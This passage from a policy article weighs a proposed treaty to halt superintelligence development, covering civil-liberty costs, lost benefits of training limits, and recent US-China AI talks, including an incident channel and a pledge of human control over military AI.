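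People might reasonably oppose the treaty even if rival countries would comply with it, because governments could abuse a system that registers chips and tracks researchers. An authoritarian government could use interviews about banned research to intimidate scientists who had criticised it, and would probably oppose a rule that offered its citizens asylum for revealing state secrets. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to build superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it, which would be much worse. But that danger arises only if somebody can control superintelligence, and the main argument for the treaty is that nobody can, so their answer is most persuasive to readers who doubt that argument. Public reports and independent courts would protect people better, though the treaty couldn't create independent courts where none exist.

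The lost benefits would also be large. People could keep using existing models, and some medical or self-driving systems could get exemptions from the training limits. But a new general-purpose model that helped with thousands of tasks would be illegal if training it took more than 10^24 operations, however safe it was. Over several decades, the losses in medical research alone might be enormous. A fixed review date, at which members had to vote to continue the halt, would make it harder for the restrictions to outlast the danger. It would also make it easier for a member that wanted to race to leave the treaty.

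### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the treaty in stages. The two countries would begin by ruling out certain uses of AI, then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify compliance.

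The United States and China have taken a few early steps. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue, but the two announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost identical. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

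A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, China might take it for a military attack. But the channel's value depends on details that were still unclear in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

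Both governments had promised another exchange in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent had planned to advance the dialogue there, so the summit may have been the promised exchange. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it does not cover how powerful a model either country may train.

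In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. On the same day, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times before the summit, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

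A more realistic next step would be for countries to notify each other before very large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, including in tests, without giving up any of them. A similar agreement for AI wouldn't require inspectors or reveal a company's methods, and each country could check the other's notices against its own satellite data. Trump and Xi could discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
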